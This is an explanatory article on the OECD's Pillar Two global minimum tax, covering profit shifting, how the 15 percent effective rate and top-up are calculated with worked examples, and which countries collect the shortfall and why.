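# The Global Minimum Tax: A Floor on Results Instead of Rules on Transactions

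## Why governments set a floor on the tax paid

The global minimum tax is a set of rules meant to make large multinational groups pay tax of at least 15 percent of their profit in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in a country, it owes the difference as a top-up tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. Officials call the tax Pillar Two because it was half of a package that more than 130 governments backed in October 2021. The first countries began charging it in 2024.

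Older rules against corporate tax avoidance apply to particular arrangements, such as an inflated royalty or an oversized loan between companies in the same group. Pillar Two applies instead to how much tax the group ends up paying. Governments changed their approach because of how groups move profit and what happened when they tried to stop one arrangement at a time.

### How a group moves its profit

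As Clifford (2017) explains in *Taxing multinationals beyond borders*, most countries treat each company in a group as a separate taxpayer, so each subsidiary owes tax in its own country. But the group decides which company owns each asset and what the companies charge one another. It can use these choices to report profit in low-tax countries, which is called profit shifting.

Suppose a drug company makes a profit of €100 million a year selling a medicine in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent. It owes €25 million in tax. The company then moves the patent to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent rate, and the subsidiary charges it €80 million a year in royalties. Royalties are deductible, so the company now reports a profit of €20 million and pays €5 million in tax. The subsidiary pays €4 million on its €80 million. Together they pay €9 million instead of €25 million, although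 the research and sales still take place where they did before.

The 25 and 5 percent are statutory rates, which are set by law. The effective rate is the tax a company pays divided by its profit, and for this group it is 9 percent. *The End of the Double Irish* (Boller, Luo and Sun, 2024) compared the two kinds of rate for 30 large US multinationals that press reports had linked to Ireland. Before the US tax reform of 2017, when the federal statutory rate was 35 percent, the firms' combined effective rate was 10 to 17 percentage points lower, depending on the year, mainly because their foreign income was taxed at low rates. Such a gap does not prove profit shifting. Between 2021 and 2023, 31 percent of the gap came from a deduction that Congress had created for foreign income from patents and similar assets held in the United States.

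The "Double Irish" worked like the patent example but used an extra company. *Heather Self (Pinsent Masons) asks if this the end for the 'double Irish' structure* describes an Irish trading company that collected the income from European sales and paid large royalties to a second company, which was incorporated in Ireland but resident in a tax haven for tax purposes. Most of the profit ended up untaxed in the second company.

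### Rules against particular arrangements

Governments responded with transaction rules, which forbid, reprice or disregard particular kinds of arrangement. The most basic is the arm's-length principle, which requires associated companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. The OECD's *Cross-border and international tax* calls it the international consensus on valuing dealings between such companies. Controlled foreign company rules let a parent's home country tax certain income of a low-taxed subsidiary as if the parent had earned it. In Clifford's example, Germany applies them to the interest and royalties of subsidiaries that pay less than 25 percent. Limits on interest deductions stop a group from loading a high-tax subsidiary with debt owed to a low-tax one. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1164* (2016) caps the deduction for net borrowing costs at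 30 percent of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Hybrid rules cover instruments and entities that two countries classify differently, for instance when a payment counts as deductible interest in one country and as a tax-free dividend in the other. General anti-abuse rules cover other arrangements. The EU's version, as the Union's legal database EUR-Lex summarises it, applies to those that lack valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality.

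Every such rule has to describe what it covers, which lets tax advisers plan around it. Clifford measured this for controlled foreign company rules, using data on subsidiaries in more than 200 countries and on 22 national versions of the rules. Profit from interest and other financial income jumped at the tax rate below which the rules apply, with a 20 percent difference between subsidiaries below that threshold and subsidiaries of the same group above it. When a reform put a subsidiary below the threshold, as Finland's cut to 24.5 percent did for German groups in 2012, its financial profit fell by an estimated 14 percent. Groups also opened more new subsidiaries just above the threshold than just below it. Clifford found that the rules did raise revenue, about half of which went to the country enforcing them, but some of the profit moved only far enough to clear the threshold. American groups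 could avoid triggering the US rules at all by setting up hybrid entities after a 1997 rule change, according to work by Mutti and Grubert that Clifford cites.

Limits on interest seem to push profit into a different channel. Saunders-Scott (2015), in *Substitution Across Methods of Profit Shifting*, found that when a country brought in such a limit, companies' earnings before interest and taxes fell by 3.8 percent. A cap on interest deductions should not touch earnings before interest, so the likely explanation is that groups began to move profit through the prices they charged their affiliates instead. (A drop in real business would look much the same in these figures.)

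Arm's-length pricing has no threshold that companies can plan around, but it depends on a market price, and there may be none for a patent that only one group owns. An inspector who thinks a payment of €80 million is too high has to work out what an unrelated company would have paid, while the group knows far more about the patent. General anti-abuse rules are deliberately vague, which makes them hard to avoid but also hard to apply, since a subsidiary with an office, some staff and a plausible business reason may well satisfy them.

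Ireland closed the Double Irish to new companies from January 2015 and let existing users keep it until 2020. But by May 2015 The Tax Adviser, a US journal for accountants, was pointing to another route through parts of Irish law that the change had not affected.

### A floor under the result

An outcome floor sets a minimum for a measured result, however that result came about. For the drug company, the result is the 5 percent tax on the patent subsidiary's profit. A 15 percent floor adds €8 million to the €4 million the subsidiary already pays, which cuts the scheme's annual saving from €16 million to €8 million. This calculation leaves out a deduction for payroll and physical assets, because a company that only holds a patent has very little of either. If the group used an internal loan or a hybrid instrument to move the same €80 million into the same country, the top-up would be the same,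 so the group gains nothing by switching methods.

The scheme still saves some tax, because 15 percent is less than 25. Governments hope fewer groups will think the remaining saving worth the legal fees, the paperwork and the risk of a dispute. *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (Hugger et al., 2024), an OECD working paper, estimates that the tax would cut shifted profits worldwide by around half.

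A top-up also removes the sudden jump in tax that the companies in Clifford's study were avoiding. Under the German rule, a subsidiary taxed at 24.9 percent could have its interest income taxed at the much higher German rate, while one taxed at 25 percent owed Germany nothing. With a top-up, a group at 14.9 percent owes only a tenth of a percentage point more. Groups therefore have little reason to cluster just above the minimum, though they still have plenty of reason to adjust the tax and profit figures used to calculate their rate.

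Tax scholars have been somewhat skeptical of minimum taxes. In *What are Minimum Taxes, and Why Might One Favor or Disfavor Them?* (2020), Shaviro asks why an ordinary tax worth keeping would need a second calculation behind it. Having two calculations also treats competitors differently. A dollar of deductible interest might save 30 cents for a company paying the ordinary tax and nothing for a rival already paying the minimum. Shaviro concludes that minimum taxes generally make sense, if at all, only where something better is politically impossible. Sheffrin, in *A Minimal Role for Minimum Taxes*, accepts them only as a backstop to a tax that may be flawed. The international tax rules fit that description fairly well, since they have already needed several rounds of repairs.

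The United States had already tried two floors of its own. The first was the alternative minimum tax of 1986, whose corporate version Congress repealed in 2017. The second, created in the same 2017 act, was a minimum tax on US groups' foreign profits, known as GILTI (for "global intangible low-taxed income"). Devereux and Vella (2023) point out in *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* that a floor applied by only one country puts that country's own multinationals at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to be headquartered elsewhere. This is less of a concern if enough countries adopt the floor together.

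### From the 2013 project to the first charges

Getting governments to set a floor took most of a decade. In 2013 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies launched a project on base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. It led to 15 final reports, published on 5 October 2015 according to *Council Directive (EU) 2017/952* (2017). Much of this work concerned transaction rules, and the EU's limits on interest and hybrids grew out of it.

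In January 2019 the OECD reopened the subject with a two-part plan, as EY recounts in *OECD releases Model Rules on the Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2021). Pillar One was to give countries a right to tax part of the profit that the very largest companies earn from customers there. Pillar Two was to deal with the problems BEPS had not solved, and by May 2019 it had become a minimum tax. The OECD published a detailed blueprint in October 2020, but governments had still not reached agreement. The talks sped up after the US Treasury published its own tax plan in April 2021 and the G7 countries reached a deal that June. On 1 July, 130 governments agreed to a minimum rate of "at least" 15 percent. On 8 October, 136 governments, now including Ireland, Estonia and Hungary, agreed to set the rate at exactly 15 percent.

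Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka stayed out. Others signed reluctantly. Argentina's economy minister said developing countries had to choose between "something bad and something worse" (quoted in Vella, 2021, *The OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework's Two-Pillar Solution*).

The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) made the tax a "common approach". No government has to adopt it, but any that does must follow the shared model, and all must accept its use by others. The tax covers multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more. Under the model rules of December 2021, a group must have reached that threshold in at least two of the previous four years. Companies without a foreign presence are exempt, as the OECD notes in *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell*, and so are government bodies, non-profits and pension funds.

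The OECD expected the tax to bring in about $150 billion a year. That would add around 6 percent to worldwide corporate tax revenue, which Vella puts at roughly $2,400 billion. The planned start in the statement was 2023, but the first charges came a year later. China, India and the United States are among the largest economies that never adopted the rules, and since January 2026 US groups have been largely exempt from other countries' charges on their low-taxed profit, as Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) describe in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*.

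### Less profit shifting, less tax competition

Some governments wanted Pillar Two to reduce profit shifting. Others also wanted it to limit tax competition, in which countries cut their rates to draw business away from one another. The average statutory rate in OECD countries fell from 43 percent in 1985 to 22 percent in 2019, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *International Tax Reform Proposals Would Limit Overseas Profit Shifting*.

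Governments disagree about whether a real factory in a low-tax country is a problem. The group that owns it has shifted no profit, since it reports the profit where it makes it. In its 2013 plan, the OECD wrote that "no or low taxation is not per se a cause of concern". But for a government worried about competition, the low rate is itself the problem. According to Devereux and Vella, countries concerned with profit shifting wanted a generous exemption for real activity, while those concerned with competition wanted a small one or none. They compromised by exempting a fixed return on payroll and tangible assets, so a very profitable factory can still owe top-up tax. From January 2020 the phrase "harmful race to the bottom" also disappeared from the negotiating texts, presumably because some governments disliked it.

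Even a limit on competition can mean just a floor under what companies pay, or also one under what host countries have reason to charge. Devereux and Vella illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose a country taxes its companies' foreign profits at 15 percent and gives no credit for tax they have paid abroad. The companies pay at least 15 percent, but the countries that compete for their investment can still undercut each other down to zero. If the home country gives a full credit, a host country's cut below 15 percent does not attract these companies, because the home country collects whatever the host gives up.

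Ireland's experience before Pillar Two shows that a fall in profit shifting need not bring a fall in tax competition. While closing the Double Irish, Ireland introduced new incentives for groups that moved their patents and other intellectual property into the country, and Boller and colleagues find signs in the trade data that many did. By 2023 Irish corporate tax receipts had reached about 6 percent of the US total, although Ireland had less than 2 percent of the US population. Groups that had once routed profit through Ireland to places like Bermuda now kept it in Ireland and paid some tax on it there. Ireland had reduced the use of one haven scheme by competing harder for the profit.

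## How the 15 percent rate is calculated

To apply the 15 percent floor, a multinational group has to work out its effective tax rate in every country where it operates, once a year. That rate is tax divided by profit, but countries define both differently, so the model rules have their own definitions. Officials call them the GloBE rules, short for "Global Anti-Base Erosion". If the rate comes out below 15 percent, the group applies this formula:

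top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (GloBE income − substance carve-out)

GloBE income is accounting profit after some adjustments. The substance carve-out is the deduction for payroll and tangible (physical) assets.

If a group's subsidiaries in one country together make a profit of €100 million, bear €9 million in tax, pay their staff €60 million a year and own tangible assets worth €80 million, the group will owe a top-up of €5.58 million. Most of the work in calculating this is establishing the profit and the tax.

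### Sorting companies by country

The group starts by assigning each of its companies to a country. The OECD's model rules, *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), include every company in the parent's consolidated accounts, which combine the whole group's figures. A branch in another country counts as a separate entity there. The rules treat a company that is not resident anywhere as the only company in a separate country, so the group cannot average its profit with more heavily taxed profit elsewhere. Groups also do separate calculations for investment funds, joint ventures and subsidiaries owned mostly by outsiders.

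### From accounting profit to GloBE income

For each company, the group takes the profit that went into the consolidated accounts, but before accountants cancel out dealings between group companies. This matters a great deal for profit shifting. The drug company's patent subsidiary, for instance, earns its €80 million in royalties from an affiliate. In the consolidated accounts, the royalty that one company receives cancels out the royalty that the other pays, so the subsidiary would appear to have earned nothing. A collection of worked examples, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2025), includes a company with no profit in the consolidated accounts and GloBE income of 35,000, because it deals only with group companies abroad. (The OECD gives many of its Pillar Two publications the same title.)

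The group then makes several adjustments. Suppose the subsidiaries in the €100 million example report a combined profit of €93 million after tax. The group adds back the €9 million of tax, because the rate compares tax with profit before tax. It subtracts €3 million of dividends from other group companies, whose profit is counted where they earned it. It also adds back €1 million that one subsidiary paid in bribes, which is a cost in the accounts but is not deductible under the rules. The result is GloBE income of €100 million.

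The rules start from the profit in a company's accounts rather than its taxable profit, because each country defines taxable profit in its own law and can make it as small as it likes. For example, a country with a 15 percent tax rate could exempt half of every company's profit. A company that makes €100 million there would pay €7.5 million. That is 15 percent of its taxable profit, so a floor based on taxable profit would not affect the company, but the payment is only 7.5 percent of the profit in its accounts.

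Financial accounts provide a similar base in every country, and large groups have to produce them anyway. Managers usually want investors to see high profits, which probably makes them less inclined to understate profit in the accounts than on a tax return. The choice was still open in November 2019, when the OECD asked for comments on it in *Global Anti-Base Erosion Proposal (“GloBE”) (Pillar Two)* (2019).

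Accounting standards are designed to inform investors, so they do not always suit a tax. For example, a company may record a gain when an asset's market value rises, years before it sells the asset. Groups can choose to count such gains only when they sell the asset, but the choice binds them for five years. They can also replace the accounting cost of paying staff in shares with the amount they deduct for local tax, which may be much larger if the share price has risen. Accounting standards also differ, so a subsidiary that cannot reasonably convert its figures to its parent's standard may use another one. It must then correct permanent differences of more than €1 million.

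### Which taxes count

Covered taxes are mainly taxes on income and profit. Taxes that a country charges in place of its normal corporate income tax also count, as do taxes on a company's retained earnings and equity. According to the OECD's short guide to the rules, sales, payroll and property taxes do not count. A country that raises a lot of money from businesses through payroll taxes can therefore still have a low effective rate. Top-up taxes do not count either. If they did, paying one would raise the rate and remove the shortfall that made the tax due.

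If the group does not expect to pay some of its current tax within three years, it cannot count that tax until it pays it. The same goes for money it has set aside in case it loses a dispute with a tax authority. If more than €1 million of the tax it has counted is still unpaid after three years, it must recalculate the original year's rate without that amount.

A parent company may have to pay some of the tax on a foreign subsidiary's interest income, as under Germany's rules on controlled foreign companies. For the parent-country and backstop charges, the group counts this as tax in the subsidiary's country, but only up to the amount needed to bring the tax rate on that interest to 15 percent. Without this limit, a high German tax on a small amount of interest could shield a lot of other untaxed profit in the subsidiary's country from the minimum tax.

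Deferred tax is harder to handle because tax law often counts income or costs in a different year from the accounts. When profit is taxed later than it appears in the accounts, the company records the future tax straight away as deferred tax.

The country in the €100 million example has a 10 percent tax rate. It taxes €70 million of the profit this year and permanently exempts €10 million under an investment incentive. It will tax the other €20 million later, because it lets companies write off machinery faster than they do in their accounts. The subsidiaries therefore owe €7 million now, and their accounts show another €2 million of deferred tax, which brings covered taxes to €9 million. If only the €7 million counted, the effective rate would be 7 percent and the top-up €7.44 million instead of €5.58 million, only because the country collects some of its tax later.

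The group has to recalculate, or "recast", deferred tax at 15 percent if the country's own rate is higher. In a country with a 25 percent rate, the accounts would show €5 million of deferred tax on the same €20 million, but only €3 million would count. The OECD explains that this stops the excess from sheltering unrelated income. The other €2 million would otherwise cover the 15 percent minimum on about €13 million of untaxed profit in the same country. Current tax above 15 percent counts in full, so it can shelter other profit in this way. Presumably the rules treat the two differently because the group has to pay current tax now, while it may not have to pay deferred tax for years.

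Some deferred tax comes due only after decades, or never. So if the deferred tax is still outstanding after five years, the group generally has to remove it from the original year's taxes and recalculate that year's top-up. The OECD's model rules exempt several common items, including write-offs of tangible assets and spending on research and development. The €2 million in the example comes from machinery, so the five-year limit does not apply. If it came from writing off a purchased patent and was still outstanding after five years, the original year's rate would fall to 7 percent and the group would owe another €1.86 million.

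Deferred tax accounting also carries losses forward, so a loss in one year reduces the top-up in later years. A group can choose a simpler method for a particular country instead. It multiplies the loss there by 15 percent and adds the result to its covered taxes once it makes a profit again. A loss of €40 million gives it €6 million to add, enough to meet the 15 percent rate on the next €40 million of profit.

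### From the rate to the bill

With both figures in hand, the rest of the calculation takes a few lines.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate | €9m ÷ €100m | 9% |
| Shortfall | 15% − 9% | 6 percentage points |
| Substance carve-out | (5% × €60m) + (5% × €80m) | €7m |
| Profit subject to top-up | €100m − €7m | €93m |
| Top-up tax | 6% × €93m | €5.58m |
| Total tax | €9m + €5.58m | €14.58m |

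The 5 percent carve-out rates are the final ones, and groups can deduct somewhat more during the first ten years.

After the top-up, the group's tax comes to 14.58 percent of its profit. This is 0.42 points short of 15 percent because the group does not pay the 6 percent top-up on the €7 million carve-out. The group calculates its effective rate on the full €100 million, so the carve-out cannot raise a country's rate from 9 to 15 percent, but it does reduce the top-up. If the carve-out is larger than the profit, the group owes no top-up even at a tax rate of zero. According to OECD Pillars' *ETR Calculation and Top-Up Tax*, the unused part of the carve-out is then lost.

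In a year with a loss, there is no profit to divide the tax by and the group usually owes nothing, but it can owe tax if local law recognises a bigger loss than the accounts do. International Tax Review's *Top 20 questions and answers on new GloBE Model Rules Commentary* describes a group with a GloBE loss of 100 and a local tax loss of 150, where the difference is permanent. The group can set the extra 50 against future taxable profit, although GloBE doesn't count it as a loss. The group therefore owes 15 percent of the 50, or 7.5, in the year of the loss. The trade journal calls this one of the more controversial parts of the model rules, and the OECD has since allowed groups to carry the amount forward instead of paying at once.

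### Averaging within a country but not across borders

Pillar Two applies the 15 percent floor to each country separately. Suppose a group makes €100 million in each of two countries and pays tax of 5 percent in one and 25 percent in the other. Altogether it pays €30 million on €200 million, or 15 percent. It still owes a top-up of 10 percent on its profit in the first country, or €10 million before any carve-out, because the high tax it pays in the second country doesn't reduce that amount.

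Worldwide averaging, or "blending", would be simpler, but it would encourage a group with highly taxed profit to add untaxed profit. For every €3 million taxed at 25 percent, the group could book €2 million in a haven with no tax and still average 15 percent. Havens could therefore keep competing for that profit with zero rates. The United States had nevertheless chosen worldwide blending for its GILTI minimum tax, and the model rules did not settle how the two systems would coexist.

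At the other extreme, the OECD could have tested every company separately. In 2019 it asked for views on all three levels of blending, according to International Tax Review's *OECD GloBE consultation focuses on details but overall design remains hazy*. *Pillar II of the digital debate* (2020) reported that by September 2020 a leaked draft showed a preference for blending by country.

Testing each company separately would be stricter than combining a group's companies in the same country. OECD Pillars gives an example with two subsidiaries in one country. One makes €5 million and pays 20 percent in tax, while the other makes €10 million and pays 10 percent. Their combined rate is 13.33 percent, and the top-up, after a carve-out for their tangible assets, is about €225,000. Tested separately, the first would owe no top-up and the second would owe €450,000.

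Many countries let the companies in a group file a joint tax return. One subsidiary may then pay the tax for all of them or use up another's losses, so a separate rate for each company would mean very little. Blending the companies' profits and taxes by country avoids this problem, but a group can still offset low-taxed profit with highly taxed profit in the same country.

### Small operations and a cheaper test

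A large group may operate in dozens of countries, and in many of them it pays tax well above 15 percent or has only a small office. The rules offer ways to skip the full calculation in those countries.

The de minimis exclusion lets a group set its top-up to zero in a country where, over the current year and the two before it, its revenue averages less than €10 million and its profit less than €1 million. Both conditions must hold. A patent company with revenue of €5 million and profit of €4 million does not qualify, but a sales office that makes a loss may. Governments give up very little this way. Even if the group pays no tax in the country, a 15 percent top-up on €1 million of profit is €150,000 a year.

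Safe harbours are meant to help groups in bigger countries. At first, groups could use a transitional safe harbour based on the country-by-country reports they already file with tax authorities. For 2026 and 2027, its simplified rate test requires at least 17 percent. A group that fails to qualify for a country in one year cannot use the transitional safe harbour there again.

In January 2026 governments agreed on a permanent replacement, the simplified-rate safe harbour. As EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes it, the group takes its profit before tax and income tax from the figures it already collects for its consolidated accounts. It must still remove most dividends and any taxes that are not covered taxes, and recast deferred tax at 15 percent, but it can leave out many of the other adjustments. If the resulting rate is at least 15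 percent, or the simplified measure shows a loss, the group owes no top-up and can skip the full calculation. A group that fails the test one year can use the safe harbour again in a later year if it meets certain requirements.

The test becomes available everywhere for financial years starting on or after 31 December 2026. Countries can allow it a year earlier in some cases, such as when only one country has the right to charge the top-up, according to OECD Pillars' *Excel Sample for the Simplified ETR Safe Harbour*.

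The simplified test would not help the group in the €100 million example. Its rate is 9 percent on either measure, so it would still have to do the full calculation. The test is useful mainly for groups that pay well above the minimum, because calculating their exact rate would not change their bill. It carries more risk for governments when a group's rate is close to 15 percent, because the group could pass the test even though the full rules would put its rate slightly below the minimum.

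Even the simplified calculation takes many pages to set out. The chapter on it in the OECD's January 2026 package, *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), takes up 58 pages, although some of that is background and explanation. The original model rules run to about 45 pages, plus 15 pages of definitions, according to the OECD. In the January package, governments promised to consider building the simplified calculation into the main rules. They also planned to finish two further tests by the middle of 2026, one for small operations and one for countries where a group earns only routine profits. In October, neither test was on the OECD's list of guidance, *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*.

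### When the reason for a low rate matters

The group in the example paid 9 percent because of a low tax rate, an exemption and some fast write-offs. With the same profit, covered taxes, payroll and tangible assets, the top-up would still be €5.58 million if the country instead had a 30 percent tax rate and had privately agreed to exempt €70 million of the group's profit. It would also be the same if much of the profit were royalties on a patent that the group had moved there the year before. Nobody would have to decide whether the private deal was fair or whether the patent transfer had a business purpose.

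The prices that group companies charge one another still matter, because the profit figure depends on them. The OECD's model rules require group companies in different countries to record the same arm's-length price for a transaction between them. Tax inspectors can therefore still dispute the drug company's royalty, but less tax depends on the outcome, because profit in the patent subsidiary would now be taxed at nearly 15 percent instead of 5.

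The model rules even contain a transaction rule. It covers loans within a group that increase a low-taxed company's expenses without a matching increase in the taxable income of a lender in a high-tax country. The low-taxed company may not deduct the cost of such a loan from its GloBE income. Whether the rule applies depends on what the group could reasonably have expected the loan to do over its lifetime, so applying it requires examining the arrangement itself.

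Other definitions favour particular industries or kinds of spending. The calculation excludes profit from international shipping if the company actually manages its ships from the country concerned. Deferred tax on machinery can count indefinitely, while deferred tax on a purchased patent counts only if it comes due within five years. Some tax credits count as extra income and others as a cut in tax, so two subsidies worth the same amount can produce different rates.

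In September 2026 the OECD added guidance that "Explicitly Conditional Taxes" are not covered taxes. These are presumably taxes that a country charges only when a group would otherwise owe a top-up elsewhere. The group still has to pay such a tax, but the payment does not raise its effective rate.

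## Who collects the shortfall, and why refusing gains little

The group in the €100 million example owes a top-up of €5.58 million. Under Pillar Two, the low-taxed country where it made the profit can collect first, then the country where its parent company is based, and then the other countries where it operates. Each can collect only what those before it have left uncollected.

The low-tax country uses a domestic top-up tax (QDMTT), the parent's country uses the income inclusion rule (IIR), and the remaining countries use the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR).

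### The same €5.58 million in four cases

If the low-taxed country has a domestic top-up tax, it collects the €5.58 million in addition to the €9 million it already receives. The parent's country must subtract this amount from its own top-up, so neither it nor any other country has anything left to charge. The low-taxed country does not have to change its general tax rate. The domestic top-up tax is optional, and *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (Cui, 2024) points out that it first appeared in the model rules, after governments had announced their agreement.

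If the low-taxed country does not collect the shortfall, the parent's country charges the parent company €5.58 million. This works much like the older rules on controlled foreign companies. Many groups own their subsidiaries through a holding company in a third country. If the parent's country has no such charge, the holding company's country can apply the income inclusion rule to the holding company.

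In the third case, none of these countries collects. The €5.58 million goes to other countries where the group has subsidiaries and the undertaxed profits rule is in force. They divide it in proportion to the group's employees and tangible assets in each country. Suppose there are two such countries, and one has two-thirds of the employees and two-thirds of the assets. It collects €3.72 million and the other collects €1.86 million. A country without the rule gets no share, however many people the group employs there.

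These countries collect the money from the group's local subsidiaries, typically by disallowing deductions. If the larger country has a 25 percent tax rate, it disallows €14.88 million of the local subsidiary's costs, which raises the subsidiary's tax bill by €3.72 million.

In the last case nobody has adopted any of the charges, and the group keeps the €5.58 million.

| Who collects the top-up | Low-taxed country receives | Parent's country receives | Other countries receive | Group pays |
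|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-taxed country | €14.58m | – | – | €14.58m |
| Parent's country | €9m | €5.58m | – | €14.58m |
| Other countries | €9m | – | €5.58m | €14.58m |
| Nobody | €9m | – | – | €9m |

The undertaxed profits rule can also apply to low-taxed profit in the parent's own country. The income inclusion rule is meant for subsidiaries abroad, so it does not cover that profit.

### The argument for joining

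The group pays €14.58 million as long as some government collects the €5.58 million shortfall. A low-taxed country that declines to collect it therefore saves the group nothing and leaves the money to another government.

Mason (2022) explains in *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery* how this is supposed to hold the agreement together. Governments that want higher corporate taxes would do better if they all raised them, but each can gain by staying out and attracting the others' companies. With the three charges in place, a country that stays out can no longer offer companies a lower tax bill. Mason took the word "diabolical" from the tax scholar Claus Staringer, who spoke admiringly of "diabolical engineering" at a conference that year. Pascal Saint-Amans, then the OECD's departing tax chief, called it "devilish logic".

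The negotiators had used a similar design against hybrid instruments. The country where a company makes a payment is supposed to deny the deduction if nobody will tax the recipient on it. If it doesn't, the recipient's country taxes the payment instead. Only one of the two countries has to act, which matters because some countries deliberately help companies use hybrids.

Mason thinks the income inclusion rule would have been unstable alone because companies could move their headquarters to countries without it. The undertaxed profits rule removes most of the benefit of moving. It also gives the parent company's country a reason to join, because otherwise other countries collect the top-up tax. According to Koch and colleagues, Devereux made a similar point in a 2023 article. Switzerland seems to have reasoned this way too. When Mason wrote, it was proposing to amend its constitution so that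 it could collect the tax itself.

This only works once enough countries have joined, because otherwise groups can arrange their business to avoid the ones that have. Mason worried that the EU would keep enough countries from joining, since its tax directives need the consent of every member state, and first Poland and then Hungary had held up the one on the minimum tax. But the EU adopted the directive in December 2022, three months after the article appeared. Changing it also requires unanimity, so it is now hard for any member to get out.

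### When staying out pays

Mason assumes that somebody else will collect the tax, which Cui questions. If nobody else does, a low-tax country that introduces a top-up tax raises the group's bill from €9 million to €14.58 million and may lose the group's investment. Cui thinks a domestic top-up tax makes sense only as a response to the income inclusion rule. That leaves open why the parent's country would adopt that rule.

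Suppose all the parent company's shareholders live in its home country. If that country's government collects the €5.58 million, the money moves from shareholders to the treasury but stays in the country, whereas if the low-taxed country collects it, the money leaves. By adopting the income inclusion rule, the parent's country gives the low-taxed country a reason to collect the top-up tax first. The parent's country then gets none of it, so it could repeal the rule without losing any top-up revenue. The low-taxed country might then drop its own top-up tax to attract investment, and the system would break down.

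Cui illustrates this with estimates for Germany by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier. If low-tax countries changed nothing, Germany could collect €5.1 to €6.7 billion a year from its multinationals' existing foreign profits. If those countries introduced their own top-up taxes, they would collect this money instead. Germany would then gain only the €1.7 to €1.9 billion that comes from its companies shifting less profit abroad.

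How bad this is for Germany depends on what its government wants. Cui assumes that governments maximise national income, so a euro of company profit counts as much as a euro of tax revenue. On that assumption, the €1.7 to €1.9 billion is only a transfer from German companies to the German treasury. But a finance minister with a deficit may well see it as a gain. Many large companies also have shareholders all over the world, so part of the money that a foreign government collects would never have belonged to Germans.

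Cui also doubts that the undertaxed profits rule can force any country to join. If it pushed the parent company's country into adopting the income inclusion rule, the low-tax country would respond with a domestic top-up tax, and the parent's country would still get nothing.

The backstop may not push low-taxed countries to join either. Suppose a group needs a return of 10 percent on any investment. A project costing $100 in a low-taxed country would earn only $9, so the government offers a $1 tax break. Another country where the group operates then charges it $1 under the undertaxed profits rule. This cancels the tax break, and the group drops the project. But the low-taxed country would also lose the project if it withdrew the tax break itself, so it has no reason to. If the group's business in the other country is only just worth keeping, the group may leave that country and keep the project.

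But if the group would keep both investments anyway, the low-taxed country does better to collect the $1 itself than to let the other country have it. Cui considers this case unusual, since a government with such an investment should have been taxing it more heavily from the start. It may be more common for profit that exists mainly on paper. A group can easily move a patent to another haven, but if enough countries have joined that the group will owe 15 percent wherever the patent goes, it has little reason to move it. The haven can then collect the tax without losing the profit.

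Cui makes one exception. If profit in a parent company's home country is low-taxed, other countries could tax it under the undertaxed profits rule, but the home country can keep that revenue by introducing its own domestic top-up tax. For the system as a whole, however, the published abstract of *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* calls the tax "incentive incompatible".

### What governments have done

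Koch and colleagues have since recorded which charges governments adopted. Their data cover 218 of the world's 223 tax systems, a term that includes places such as Jersey and Hong Kong.

| Tax systems with | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Income inclusion rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

By 2026, 33 tax systems had all three charges, 30 had one or two, and 155 had none. Of the 63 with at least one, all but Oman had a domestic top-up tax.

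The 155 non-adopters are weak evidence that countries gain by refusing. Most of them have ordinary tax rates of 15 percent or more, although tax holidays may put some groups below that. The 33 systems with rates below 15 percent in 2021 are a better test, and 16 of them had a domestic top-up tax by 2026. Of the 14 with no corporate tax in 2021, six had a top-up tax by 2026. Bermuda counts as a non-adopter here, but in 2025 it introduced a 15 percent corporate tax only on groups above the €750 million threshold, which has much the same effect.

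The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands have adopted none of the minimum tax rules, which fits Cui's argument fairly well. The Cayman Islands hold about 6 percent of US direct investment abroad and almost 10 percent of China's, and the British Virgin Islands hold another 12 percent of China's. Neither the United States nor China has the income inclusion rule. A German group with low-taxed profit in the Cayman Islands still owes the top-up tax to Germany, so the islands give up that revenue, presumably because their governments think keeping groups from countries without the rule is worth more.

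Koch and colleagues also tested whether countries respond to their investors. For each of 104 countries, they calculated what share of the ten places that invest most there had adopted the income inclusion rule. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. They found no such link for the undertaxed profits rule. Both results fit Cui's theory that low-taxed countries respond to the parent's country and mostly ignore the backstop.

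The estimates are imprecise, though. Judging by the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 15 points, rather than 7.7. The regression also doesn't control for EU membership. EU countries invest heavily in one another, and the directive obliges most of them to adopt these charges, so some of the link may reflect EU law rather than governments responding to their investors. And since every country with the undertaxed profits rule also has the income inclusion rule, their effects are hard to separate.

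Among parent countries, China, India and the United States stayed out, as Cui's argument would suggest, and the number of systems with the income inclusion rule rose by only one from 2025 to 2026. But the tax has not collapsed so far, and countries outside the EU such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have adopted all three charges. The exemption for US groups from the second and third charges may be a harder test of whether the tax lasts. Koch and colleagues warn that the exemption could give havens less reason to keep their domestic top-up taxes.

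### One rate for large groups, another for everyone else

A low-tax country that joins can keep its low rate for most companies. Ireland's general rate is still 12.5 percent and Hungary's is 9 percent, and both charge a top-up only to groups above the €750 million threshold. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) estimates that about 30 percent of multinationals are above the threshold and that they earn roughly 90 percent of all multinationals' profits. The others still earn more than €300 billion in profit.

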